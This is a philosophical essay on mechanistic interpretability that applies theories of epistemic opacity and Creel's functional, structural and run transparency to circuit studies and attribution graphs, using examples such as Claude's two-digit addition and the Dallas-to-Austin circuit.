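# Transparency and Understanding in Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks

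## Background: circuits, opacity and the question of understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through very many simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those operations. The people who build such a network can usually measure how well it performs a task, but they often cannot explain how it performs it.

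Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing account. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Much of the work consists of circuit studies, which identify the internal parts that produce one behaviour and describe how those parts interact. What it would mean for a person to understand a network through such a description is a philosophical question. Philosophers of science were already studying a closely related question about computer simulations before circuit studies of modern networks began.

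### Why readable numbers do not explain a network

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the computer follows. In machine learning, according to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), developers choose the system's general architecture, a learning algorithm and the material from which the system will learn. The algorithm then runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight (the strength of one connection) slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network performs the task with weights that no one selected. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Zednik considers this an advantage as well as a problem, because training often finds subtle solutions that people would have been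 unlikely to think of. But it also means that there is no designer who knows the solution and can be asked about it.

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every weight and intermediate result. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that these networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But people lack a way to read the numbers that connects them to the subject matter of the task. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone writing out an entire language model as one mathematical function. The description would be complete, but they think it would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a given context. By contrast, a person can open a mechanical clock and watch the mechanism at work.

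Zednik gives two reasons for the difficulty. First, weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Second, networks often form high-level representations that do not correspond to individual weights. When they do, someone who knew every weight would still not know what explains the behaviour.

### Layers, neurons and features

Most circuit studies now examine transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and a typical layer has two kinds of component, attention and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention lets the computation at one token draw on information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron processes each token's list separately. Its neurons each add up their inputs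 according to their weights and pass on a single number, the neuron's activation. Both components add their results to a running total that later layers take as input. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Some neurons come close to standing for one thing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka mention curve detectors in image networks, which respond to pictures containing a curve. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

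For this reason, researchers have largely stopped using single neurons as their unit of analysis and look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity (typically a pattern across many neurons) that tends to correspond to a concept people can recognise. This correspondence is imperfect. For example, one feature that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain how a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Barez and colleagues also caution that a network may use concepts for which people have no word, and that finding one direction that controls a behaviour does not show that the network represents the matter nowhere else.

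### What a circuit is

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a simple example. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude answers "Austin". The researchers found features for Dallas being in Texas, followed by features for Austin being the capital of Texas, which suggests that Claude combined two facts rather than recalling a memorised answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

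Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of circuit research. In the first, researchers look for the components that suffice for a whole task, such as comparing two numbers, and test the result on a dataset of examples. In the second, they trace how features lead to the output on one input, as in the Dallas case. Both kinds of result have the form of what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation. In Millière and Buckner's account, such an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. On this view, intervention is the proper test, because a part counts as a cause only if changing it would change the effect.

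The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has compared interpreting a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program from its machine instructions. The comparison fits well in that both can be read in full but are hard to follow. It fits less well in that someone wrote the compiled program in a language meant for people, so there is an original to recover, while a trained network never had one.

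### How researchers make an attribution graph

The circuit descriptions that matter most here are attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one worked example from *Circuit Tracing*, a small language model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The researchers explain this in five steps.

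1. They train a replacement model. This is a more interpretable model, built out of features, that learns to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons of the original network and then takes their place. The original attention components stay.
2. They run the one prompt and record which features become active. Because the imitation is inexact, they add correction terms that make up the difference on this prompt, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values these had in the original.
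3. They trace influences backwards from the output, calculating how much each active feature contributed to each later one. Here, features for the word "Digital" feed into features that promote its first letter, and those feed into features that promote "DAG".
4. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, and gather what remains into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on this prompt. Three separate features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only its initial D matters here, so the three become one box.
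5. They test the graph by intervention. They return to the original network, suppress a group of features, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group did weaken the features that promote "DA".

The last step matters because the replacement model could reach the right output by a different route from the original. How accurately it imitates the original and how much its errors matter are large, separate questions. Because the second step holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no visible influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly through the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

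Making a circuit diagram takes a good deal of human judgement. The researchers generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method of grouping features covered all the cases they needed. The boxes in a finished diagram partly reflect what its makers considered relevant.

### Opacity is relative to an agent

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. He was replying to two critics who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He argued that science now relies on processes that exceed human abilities, while theories of knowledge still centre on a human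 knower.

Humphreys says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. He gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step essential to the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Zednik offers a definition that suits neural networks. An element is a part, step or state of the system, and it is epistemically relevant for an agent who can cite it to explain something else the system does. Under this definition, an engineer can have every weight and still call the network a black box, because the weights are the wrong elements for the explanation the engineer wants. It also follows that a network's opacity depends on the agent and can change over time. The same network can be opaque to a regulator but less so to a researcher who has studied it for a month, and it can become less opaque to that researcher over the month.

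The word "all" makes the definition strict, because a single unknown relevant element is enough for opacity. Circuit studies describe only parts of a network, so by that standard they leave every large network opaque. Humphreys notes that readers could define partial opacity for themselves, and for circuit research the partial notion is surely the useful one. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) raises the harder problem that it is never clear in advance which knowledge will be relevant. This is a practical problem for attribution graphs, since a feature that researchers prune on one prompt may be central to the computation on the next.

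Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X when it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all of its relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean practically impossible, given limited time, money and computing power, rather than logically impossible. The phrase "given the nature of X" suggests a firmer limit than a shortage of money, but the practical reading fits the rest of the paper, where Humphreys is impatient with appeals to what someone could work out "in principle". If the limit is practical, tools that make better use of a researcher's time can move it, and attribution graphs are an attempt at such a tool. Duede makes impossibility part of the definition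 of opacity itself, which merges Humphreys's two notions and makes the prospects of circuit research look worse than they do under Humphreys's weaker definition.

### Explanation, understanding and their objects

The written result of a successful circuit study is an explanation, which does not by itself give anyone understanding. Beisbart distinguishes the two in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). An explanation consists of language that describes a mechanism, or the causes of something, in a way that leads to a statement of what is being explained. Understanding belongs to an agent and requires more. The explanation must be correct, at least in its central respects, and the agent must accept it in some sense, be able to draw inferences with it, and be justified in accepting it. Beisbart drew these conditions from several existing accounts and modeled them on the old analysis of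 knowledge as justified true belief. The justification condition is the most contestable, and Beisbart concedes that few accounts state it.

Someone who has read the summary of the Dallas circuit can repeat that the computation goes through Texas, but someone who understands why the model answered "Austin" can also predict, before seeing the experiment, that replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento", and has some reason to believe the circuit description. Even a good attribution graph, stored in a file, meets none of the conditions on the agent.

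Understanding a network also differs from using it to understand the world. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), explains this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and any coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. Someone can easily understand this model without learning why any real city is segregated, which would require evidence that real people move house for such reasons. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks is also a lack of such evidence, rather than the networks' opacity. Beisbart is less hopeful. He argues that a scientist can learn from a weather-predicting network why it will rain tomorrow only if the network contains an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does.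 Duede describes a case where this question hardly arises. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, used it to see which properties mattered, and formed a conjecture that they could justify independently.

Circuit explanations belong to the other side of this distinction because they explain the network itself. Whether networks understand anything is a separate question. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that they often do, in a sense that falls short of the scientific ideal. Circuit studies give people an account of a network, which raises the questions of what kind of understanding that account makes possible and whose understanding it is.

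## Three forms of transparency: the algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys thought that computational science would often have to do without transparency. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, agrees that scientists often depend on systems that nobody can make fully transparent. But she thinks it is too early to give up on transparency, because it comes in three forms and people can have one without the others. Someone who cannot know everything about a system can still look for the kind of knowledge a particular task requires.

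One of Creel's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator where software discards all but 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists have considered giving this job to deep learning, which is faster, but then nobody could reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another. Creel gives two reasons why physicists are right to worry about this. First, explaining something by its mechanism requires access to the mechanism's parts and their relations. Second, people need some view of the process to detect artifacts, her term for results the designers did not expect or want, since there is often no independent way to check a computation. She considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access to the system, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training.

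### What each form is knowledge of

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages and with different arrangements of parts, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how a particular program is put together.

Climate models often lack this form of transparency. Modellers assemble them from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, vegetation and so on, and the additions require more and more kludges. A kludge is a local fix that makes the program work but has no theoretical motivation, such as representing the formation of raindrops more accurately. A climate model can therefore appear to follow a tidy algorithm when its kludges have changed that algorithm.

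Structural transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm is realized in code. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project whose scientists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran). Comparing the results exposed coding errors, and the scientists had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the two packages agreed. Until then, cosmologists had been unaware of the integration errors. They knew what the packages were supposed to calculate, but not exactly how each one did it.

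Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, powerful cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments of balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, corrupting the data. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would miss the fault, because it arose in one machine on one flight. Balloon experiments therefore use circuits that are less susceptible to such flips and can detect and repair them.

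Creel also treats biased data as a matter of run transparency. Some courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased too, and reading the algorithm or the code won't show this. This example fits the definition less well than the cosmic rays do, because the bias comes from years of policing, and a person who inspected every detail of one defendant's run would probably miss it.

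### Whether one form brings another with it

Creel says a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. This claim conflicts with two earlier accounts. One is from a 2004 book by Humphreys, who called a model transparent when people can break it into modular steps, each acceptable both alone and in combination with the rest. Creel reads him as expecting this decomposition to yield the algorithm as well.

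1. If decomposition yielded the algorithm, anyone who could divide a program into steps would know its algorithm.
2. People can divide any program into steps. The path of execution is always traceable, and most modern code comes already divided into functions with one task each, such as multiplying two matrices.
3. With a large program, people who have all the steps may still be unable to tell how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.
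4. Decomposition therefore does not guarantee knowledge of the algorithm.

She adds that the obstacle is size, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. She thinks Humphreys was wrong to blame the speed of computers, because even the simplest calculation happens too fast for a person to follow, yet anyone can examine it afterwards.

The argument works against the weak kind of decomposition described in the second step. Humphreys required more, because his steps also had to be acceptable in combination. Creel's own definition of structural transparency also requires more. She calls Humphreys's decomposition only a partial form of it, and the full form includes understanding how the parts together support the algorithm. It is hard to see how anyone could understand that without knowing the algorithm. The cosmology case therefore supports well her claim that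 people can know an algorithm without knowing how the code realizes it. Her claim that they can also know the structure without the algorithm holds only if knowing the structure means little more than being able to trace it.

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who also drew attention to the kludges, gave the second account. They held that people understand a climate model when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures, and argued that for some complex models no method could achieve this. Creel classifies their criterion as a form of structural transparency that is less demanding than Humphreys's, because it does not require knowing how the sub-models relate to one another. She uses a model of elections that Ray Fair published in 1978 to show that meeting this criterion does not guarantee functional transparency. In Fair's model, a strong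 economy outweighs other factors and returns the party in power. A political scientist can trace the model's success to the economic component without knowing why a strong economy correlates with re-election.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the rule in Fair's model is easy to state, so the model is not functionally opaque. The political scientist does not understand elections, and Sullivan's work on machine learning models gives good reason to distinguish understanding elections from understanding the model. Creel's cosmic ray example, in which the failure does not lie in any sub-model, is a better reply to Lenhard and Winsberg.

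### Why one traceable path is not enough

In computer science, Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. Creel considers this an improvement on Humphreys because it limits the time and treats calculations, rather than lines of code, as the steps. But she objects that tracing how one input leads to one output does not make the whole model transparent. A program may be far too complex to understand and still have a few simple routes through it. If tracing one route were enough, such a program would count as transparent because someone could trace an input that immediately produces an error message.

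Lipton could answer that the person must be able to trace every path, and he does present simulatability as a property of the entire model. Creel replies that there are infinitely many possible inputs. To follow every path, or even to know that none is missing, a person would need a map of the program's parts and their relations, and she calls having such a map structural transparency. Knowing how the parts relate is therefore more basic than having traced any collection of paths.

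Interpretability researchers have a similar reason for studying weights. Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can learn what a network does by going through its inputs. Yet people can reverse-engineer ordinary programs with vast input spaces, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, which people can use in the same way if they can learn to read it.

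Creel's error-message example does not carry over directly to neural networks. An ordinary program branches, so a simple input may use only a small part of the code. Many networks perform the same sequence of operations on every input, so a person who traced a single input would pass through all the weights. But different inputs activate different neurons and features, and the objection applies at that level, since a description of the features active on one input omits those that matter only on others. This seriously limits explanations of a single prompt, such as attribution graphs.

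### The algorithm that learns and the algorithm learned

People wrote the climate and cosmology programs, but with a trained network it is less clear what the algorithm is. Creel observes in a note that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and another that is the resulting decision procedure. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" for knowledge of the learning algorithm. Creel's functional transparency covers both, and she invites others to draw finer distinctions where these help.

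People usually know the first algorithm well and the second poorly, so it is misleading to call a network functionally transparent or opaque without saying which algorithm is meant.

Creel argues that the learned algorithm can remain unknown even when people can read every weight. She starts from the perceptron, a simple network from 1958, which returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the perceptron computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. In both cases, anyone can work out the rule from the weights and threshold.

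In a deep network with thousands of neurons, someone with the weights and an image could in principle calculate every neuron's response and predict the classification. But they would not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network follows a different pattern. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. She seems right about large networks, but the perceptron suggests that they differ from small ones in degree. As networks grow, reading the weights eventually stops revealing the rule, but there is no obvious reason why better methods could not reveal it in larger networks.

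### What counts as code in a neural network

Structural transparency is knowledge of how an algorithm is realized in code, and there are three candidates for the code of a trained network.

In the most literal sense, a neural network's code is its program text, a file in a language such as Python that lists the layers and the operations in each. Engineers can understand this text completely but learn very little from it about the network's behaviour, because the same text can run a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises tumours, depending on the weights.

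The weights are a second candidate for the code. Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. On this view, structural transparency would resemble understanding a program from its machine code.

The last candidate is a structure that researchers find in the weights. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes the aim as turning the weights into something like the source code that a trained network lacks. In one image network, for instance, a neuron that detects cars receives input from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel detectors in the lower part. Once researchers know that one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars, they can read the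 weight between them as part of an instruction instead of only a number.

This third reading best fits Creel's definition, which requires parts whose interactions support the algorithm. But the code is then a circuit description, which is a hypothesis, whereas a program text exists before anyone studies it. Two research groups could divide the same weights into different parts. Researchers also have no agreed definition of the parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the concept of a feature "central yet elusive", and Olah admits he has no fully satisfactory definition.

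The third reading also brings structural and functional transparency closer together. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how researchers traced the way the first four layers of the image network InceptionV1 build up to a family of ten curve-detecting neurons in the fifth. They then wrote the inferred algorithm into a new network from scratch. To do this, they had to know both which procedure the circuit follows and how the weights carry it out, so they gained both forms of transparency for this small part of the network. But InceptionV1 has 22 layers and more than five million parameters, so they were still far from knowing the algorithm of the whole network.

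Combining Creel's three forms with her two algorithms gives six different things that a person might know about a machine learning system.

| Form of transparency | The program that trains | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The rule that adjusts the weights | The procedure by which the network turns inputs into outputs |
| Structural | How the training software carries out that rule | How the network's parts carry out that procedure |
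| Run | One training run, with its data and hardware | The processing of one input on one machine |

### Two tools that are hard to classify

Creel tests her division on two existing methods for making networks less opaque. One is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains single decisions. Suppose a medical system diagnoses a patient with flu from hundreds or thousands of small factors. LIME queries the system from the outside and fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum of a few factors, to its answers for cases similar to this patient's. The doctor receives a short list, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue. Creel concludes that LIME gives a type of functional transparency for that one decision only, and adds nothing to structural or run transparency.

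LIME probably does not give even this. Functional transparency was knowledge of the whole system's algorithm, and Creel herself argued that understanding one path cannot substitute for understanding the model. She also concedes that the original system never builds a weighted sum of symptoms. Many algorithms could produce the same diagnoses for patients similar to this one, and LIME does not show which one the system uses. More accurately, the doctor learns something about the system's behaviour near one case, which can still be valuable. If toe injuries turned out to count towards a diagnosis of myopia, someone would know to investigate.

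The other method is feature visualization. Researchers start with an image of random noise and change it step by step so that the network classifies it more strongly as, say, a dumbbell. When Google researchers did this with the network behind DeepDream, an image tool, the pictures showed dumbbells with forearms attached. They suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel classifies this as run transparency, because the researchers learned something about the training data.

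The verdict seems odd at first, because feature visualization does not examine how the network processed any real photograph. It makes more sense if the run in question is the training run, which did have real photographs as its input. Even then, the researchers inferred what the photographs contained from what the network had learned. They found directly that arms raise the network's confidence that an image shows a dumbbell. This finding belongs under functional transparency because it is about the learned procedure.

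Other writers classify the technique differently. Rabiza treats visualizations as an aid to decomposing a network into parts, which would make them a source of structural transparency. Olah, who applies the technique to single neurons rather than whole categories, compares the pictures to variable names. He considers them useful labels that give some evidence of what a neuron does, but he regards the weights as the code. The definitions are clear enough, but they do not settle how to classify a method that directly produces one kind of knowledge and supports guesses about another.

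### Later refinements

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, consider Creel's division "not detailed enough" because it concentrates on a system's inner structure and leaves out matters such as the quality and format of the information the system learns from data. They instead separate the training sample, the training engine (the procedures that learn from the sample) and the learned model. The engine and the model each have five levels of description: the functions computed, the procedures for computing them, the algorithms, the programs and the physical execution. Creel's three forms correspond roughly to the last three levels.

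Making the training sample a separate item is a clear improvement, because the biased arrest records and the missing armless dumbbells belong there. The five levels help less with trained networks than with software that people designed, where someone specified the functions and chose the procedures. Nobody did this for a learned model, so researchers have to infer its upper levels from the weights, and they are still uncertain what the right parts are.

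Greif describes a different kind of gap in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, which supports part of Creel's case without discussing her. He notes that the same elementary operations can make up very different higher-level processes, and that different sets of operations can carry out the same process. Knowing how every element works therefore does not reveal what the whole does. Greif compares the elements of a computer model to the letters of an alphabet, which have no meaning of their own and contribute to meaning only within words and sentences.

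Greif also separates how a model operates from what it represents, and explaining the first need not explain the second. None of Creel's three forms clearly covers what a model represents, but circuit studies depend on it. The Dallas circuit explains why Claude answered "Austin" only if the features labelled "Texas" represent Texas. A researcher could know all the arithmetic that connects those features to the output and still be wrong about what they represent.

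Rabiza applies Creel's division to mechanistic explanations of networks. He thinks they can support structural transparency but may fall short of the other two forms, for two reasons. The first is that breaking a model into its component functions does not fully reveal the rules that govern the whole. The second is that researchers usually analyse the network as a mathematical object, which leaves out faults from the hardware or from compiling the code. The first point fits the curve detectors, where complete knowledge of a small circuit left most of the network unexplained. The second is too broad for studies of a single prompt, which also ignore the hardware but do record what that input activated inside the network. Creel counts the input data as part of the run.

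## What an attribution graph of one prompt makes transparent

An attribution graph starts from a single prompt, so it seems to give run transparency, Creel's term for knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion. If it gives only that, someone could read many graphs without learning which algorithm the network follows. Two-digit addition is a good test case because researchers can run every possible problem and compare one graph with what the network does on all the others.

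### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95, back to the two numbers. To find out what each feature responds to, they also ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity against the two numbers. A diagonal line on the plot means the feature responds to a particular sum, while a regular grid means it responds to something like the last digits.

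The model adds along several parallel paths, rather than working through the columns from right to left as children learn at school. One path deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths deal with approximate size. On the roughest, features for a number around 30 and a number around 59 lead to features for a sum of about 92, while another path works at moderate precision. The results are combined in later layers, where they favour 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the size path stayed mostly intact, which suggests that the paths are separate.

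Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for the pair 6 and 9 a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the network needs such features. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two numbers and was active for both 1+4 and 2+3. Since 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same four numbers, their combined input is the same, and at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step to detect a sum, and the lookup table features provide it. This argument applies to addition in general, not only to 36+59.

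### Which part of an edge depends on the prompt

Each edge in the graph has a strength, which Ameisen and colleagues define as follows:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here s is the source feature and t is the target feature. The source's activity on this prompt is a(s), and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the effect of one unit of source activity on the target. If the source has an activity of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, the edge contributes 1.5 to the target. A feature's total input is the sum of all its incoming edges.

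The activity a(s) depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight depends on the prompt only in part, because one feature can directly influence another in two ways. If both features are at the same token, the source can add its output to the running total from which the target later reads. The strength of this influence depends on how well the source's output vector matches the target's input vector. Both vectors are fixed after training, so this part of the weight, V(s→t), is the same for every prompt. The source can also influence the target through attention, and the strength of that influence depends on how much one token attends to another, which changes with the prompt. In the addition graph, features at the token for 36 can affect features at the equals sign only through attention. Once the information is there, lookup table features can activate sum features through fixed weights.

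Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already derived this separation for a simpler kind of replacement model in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They explain that the fixed part is useful because a test on one input leaves questions open. If such a test shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate that later feature too, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without having this effect.

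### The argument that a graph describes only a run

The case for calling the result run transparency can be set out in five steps.

1. Researchers build the graph for one input. They correct the errors of the replacement model for that input alone, so the corrected model behaves identically to the original "only on the given input", as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) puts it.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at the values these had on that input, so even the virtual weights partly reflect the prompt.
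3. Another input may activate other features and use other paths.
4. To know the algorithm of the whole network, a person must know the rules by which it treats any input.
5. The graph therefore gives knowledge of a run and not of the algorithm.

The first two premises are true by construction, and the fourth follows from Creel's definition. Good evidence supports the third. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. But the replacement model may have split one broad feature into several narrow ones. This is a known fault of the technique, and the researchers found that features became more specific as they made the replacement model larger. The result therefore does not show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has many procedures for producing one word.

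*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on different bands of inputs and detected a small difference in the positions at which they used their shared edges. The paper is similarly cautious and does not conclude that the circuits have different functions, because it did not test whether position-specific versions would work on the other bands. Two graphs can look different even when the network follows the same rule in both cases.

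The argument shows that one graph cannot establish the network's algorithm, but the graph is still about more than one run, because the labels on its nodes depend on many other inputs. Nobody could tell from 36+59 alone that a feature stands for the digits 6 and 9 rather than for a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues confused the two when they labelled features from ordinary text, and they recognised the mistake only from the plots of all 10,000 problems. A graph therefore combines edge strengths that are specific to one prompt with node labels that are general claims about how features behave.

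### Whether "run transparency" is the right name

Creel's definition of run transparency includes the hardware and the input data, and an attribution graph reveals little about either. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit and changed an activation, the graph would include the altered number without marking it as a fault. The graph does include the prompt, whose tokens are the starting nodes. But it contains no information about where the model's training text came from, so it would not reveal a problem like the biased arrest records.

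A log of every activation on 36+59 would provide better run transparency than a graph, because it would be more complete, whereas the graph replaces part of the network with an imitation. The graph adds a division into parts with roles, such as detecting a particular pair of last digits. In Creel's scheme, knowing these parts and their roles falls under structure and function.

One run can also produce several graphs, because an attribution graph explains a single number, usually the score of one possible next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same method to trace influences back from the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the network's activity.

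Creel's classification of LIME is another reason to doubt the label. She says LIME gives functional transparency because it provides "the parts of the algorithm used to make the particular decision". This description fits an attribution graph much better than LIME, which only queries a system from the outside. If LIME gives functional transparency about one decision, then so does the addition graph.

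"Functional transparency about one decision" describes the addition graph better than "run transparency" does, although the phrase is awkward because functional transparency was supposed to cover the whole system. Someone who has studied the graph knows that Claude paired the last digits, estimated the size of the sum and combined the results, but knows very little about the run as an event on a particular machine. The qualifier "about one decision" is necessary because the graph alone does not show whether Claude adds 36 and 58 the same way.

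### Reading the weights without a prompt

The fixed weights V(s→t) might help a person get from an explanation of one decision to an understanding of the algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues call them global weights because they connect features in the same way on every prompt. In principle, a person could read them as a description of what the replacement model does on every input. In a small example, Dunefsky and colleagues used a model's weights to calculate how strongly each token in its vocabulary would directly activate one feature, without running any text. The highest-scoring tokens were word endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggested that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

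Interference makes the weights of most features much harder to read. Millions of features write to and read from the same running total, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Their vectors overlap, so almost every feature has some weight to almost every later one. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, even though it never affects the model's behaviour on ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest global weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

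Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the problem in small artificial models that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two models from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They report that their group turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. An edge in the graph is a weight multiplied by an activity, so a weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing, and inactive targets do not appear. Restricting the graph to one prompt therefore makes it readable, though less general.

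A later study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer network. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so ignoring small weights would not solve the problem. Removing the 70% of weights that affected the output least raised the network's prediction error by only 0.01 nats. But the helpful weights still outnumbered the original network's 2.9 million parameters, so even without interference, the description in terms of features was larger than the network.

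Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

corrected weight = V(s→t) × E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the average of their product is zero and the connection disappears. After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the formula can make a tiny weight look important when two features often occur together. It also handles suppression badly. Features for familiar names, for example, suppress features that lead Claude to reply that it cannot answer. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the formula removes a connection that matters.

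V(s→t) holds for every input, while the corrected weight depends on the text used to compute the averages, so it describes what the network usually does. An unusual input could activate two features that are almost never active together, and the weight between them would then matter, so a description of the algorithm on all inputs has to include interference weights. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

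### A map of two-digit addition

Researchers can also reduce interference by studying a narrow set of inputs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems and examined the global weights between them. For their smaller 18-layer model, they published an interactive map of all 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition. They could interpret most of the connections within this domain. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table features for 6+9 and for 7+8.

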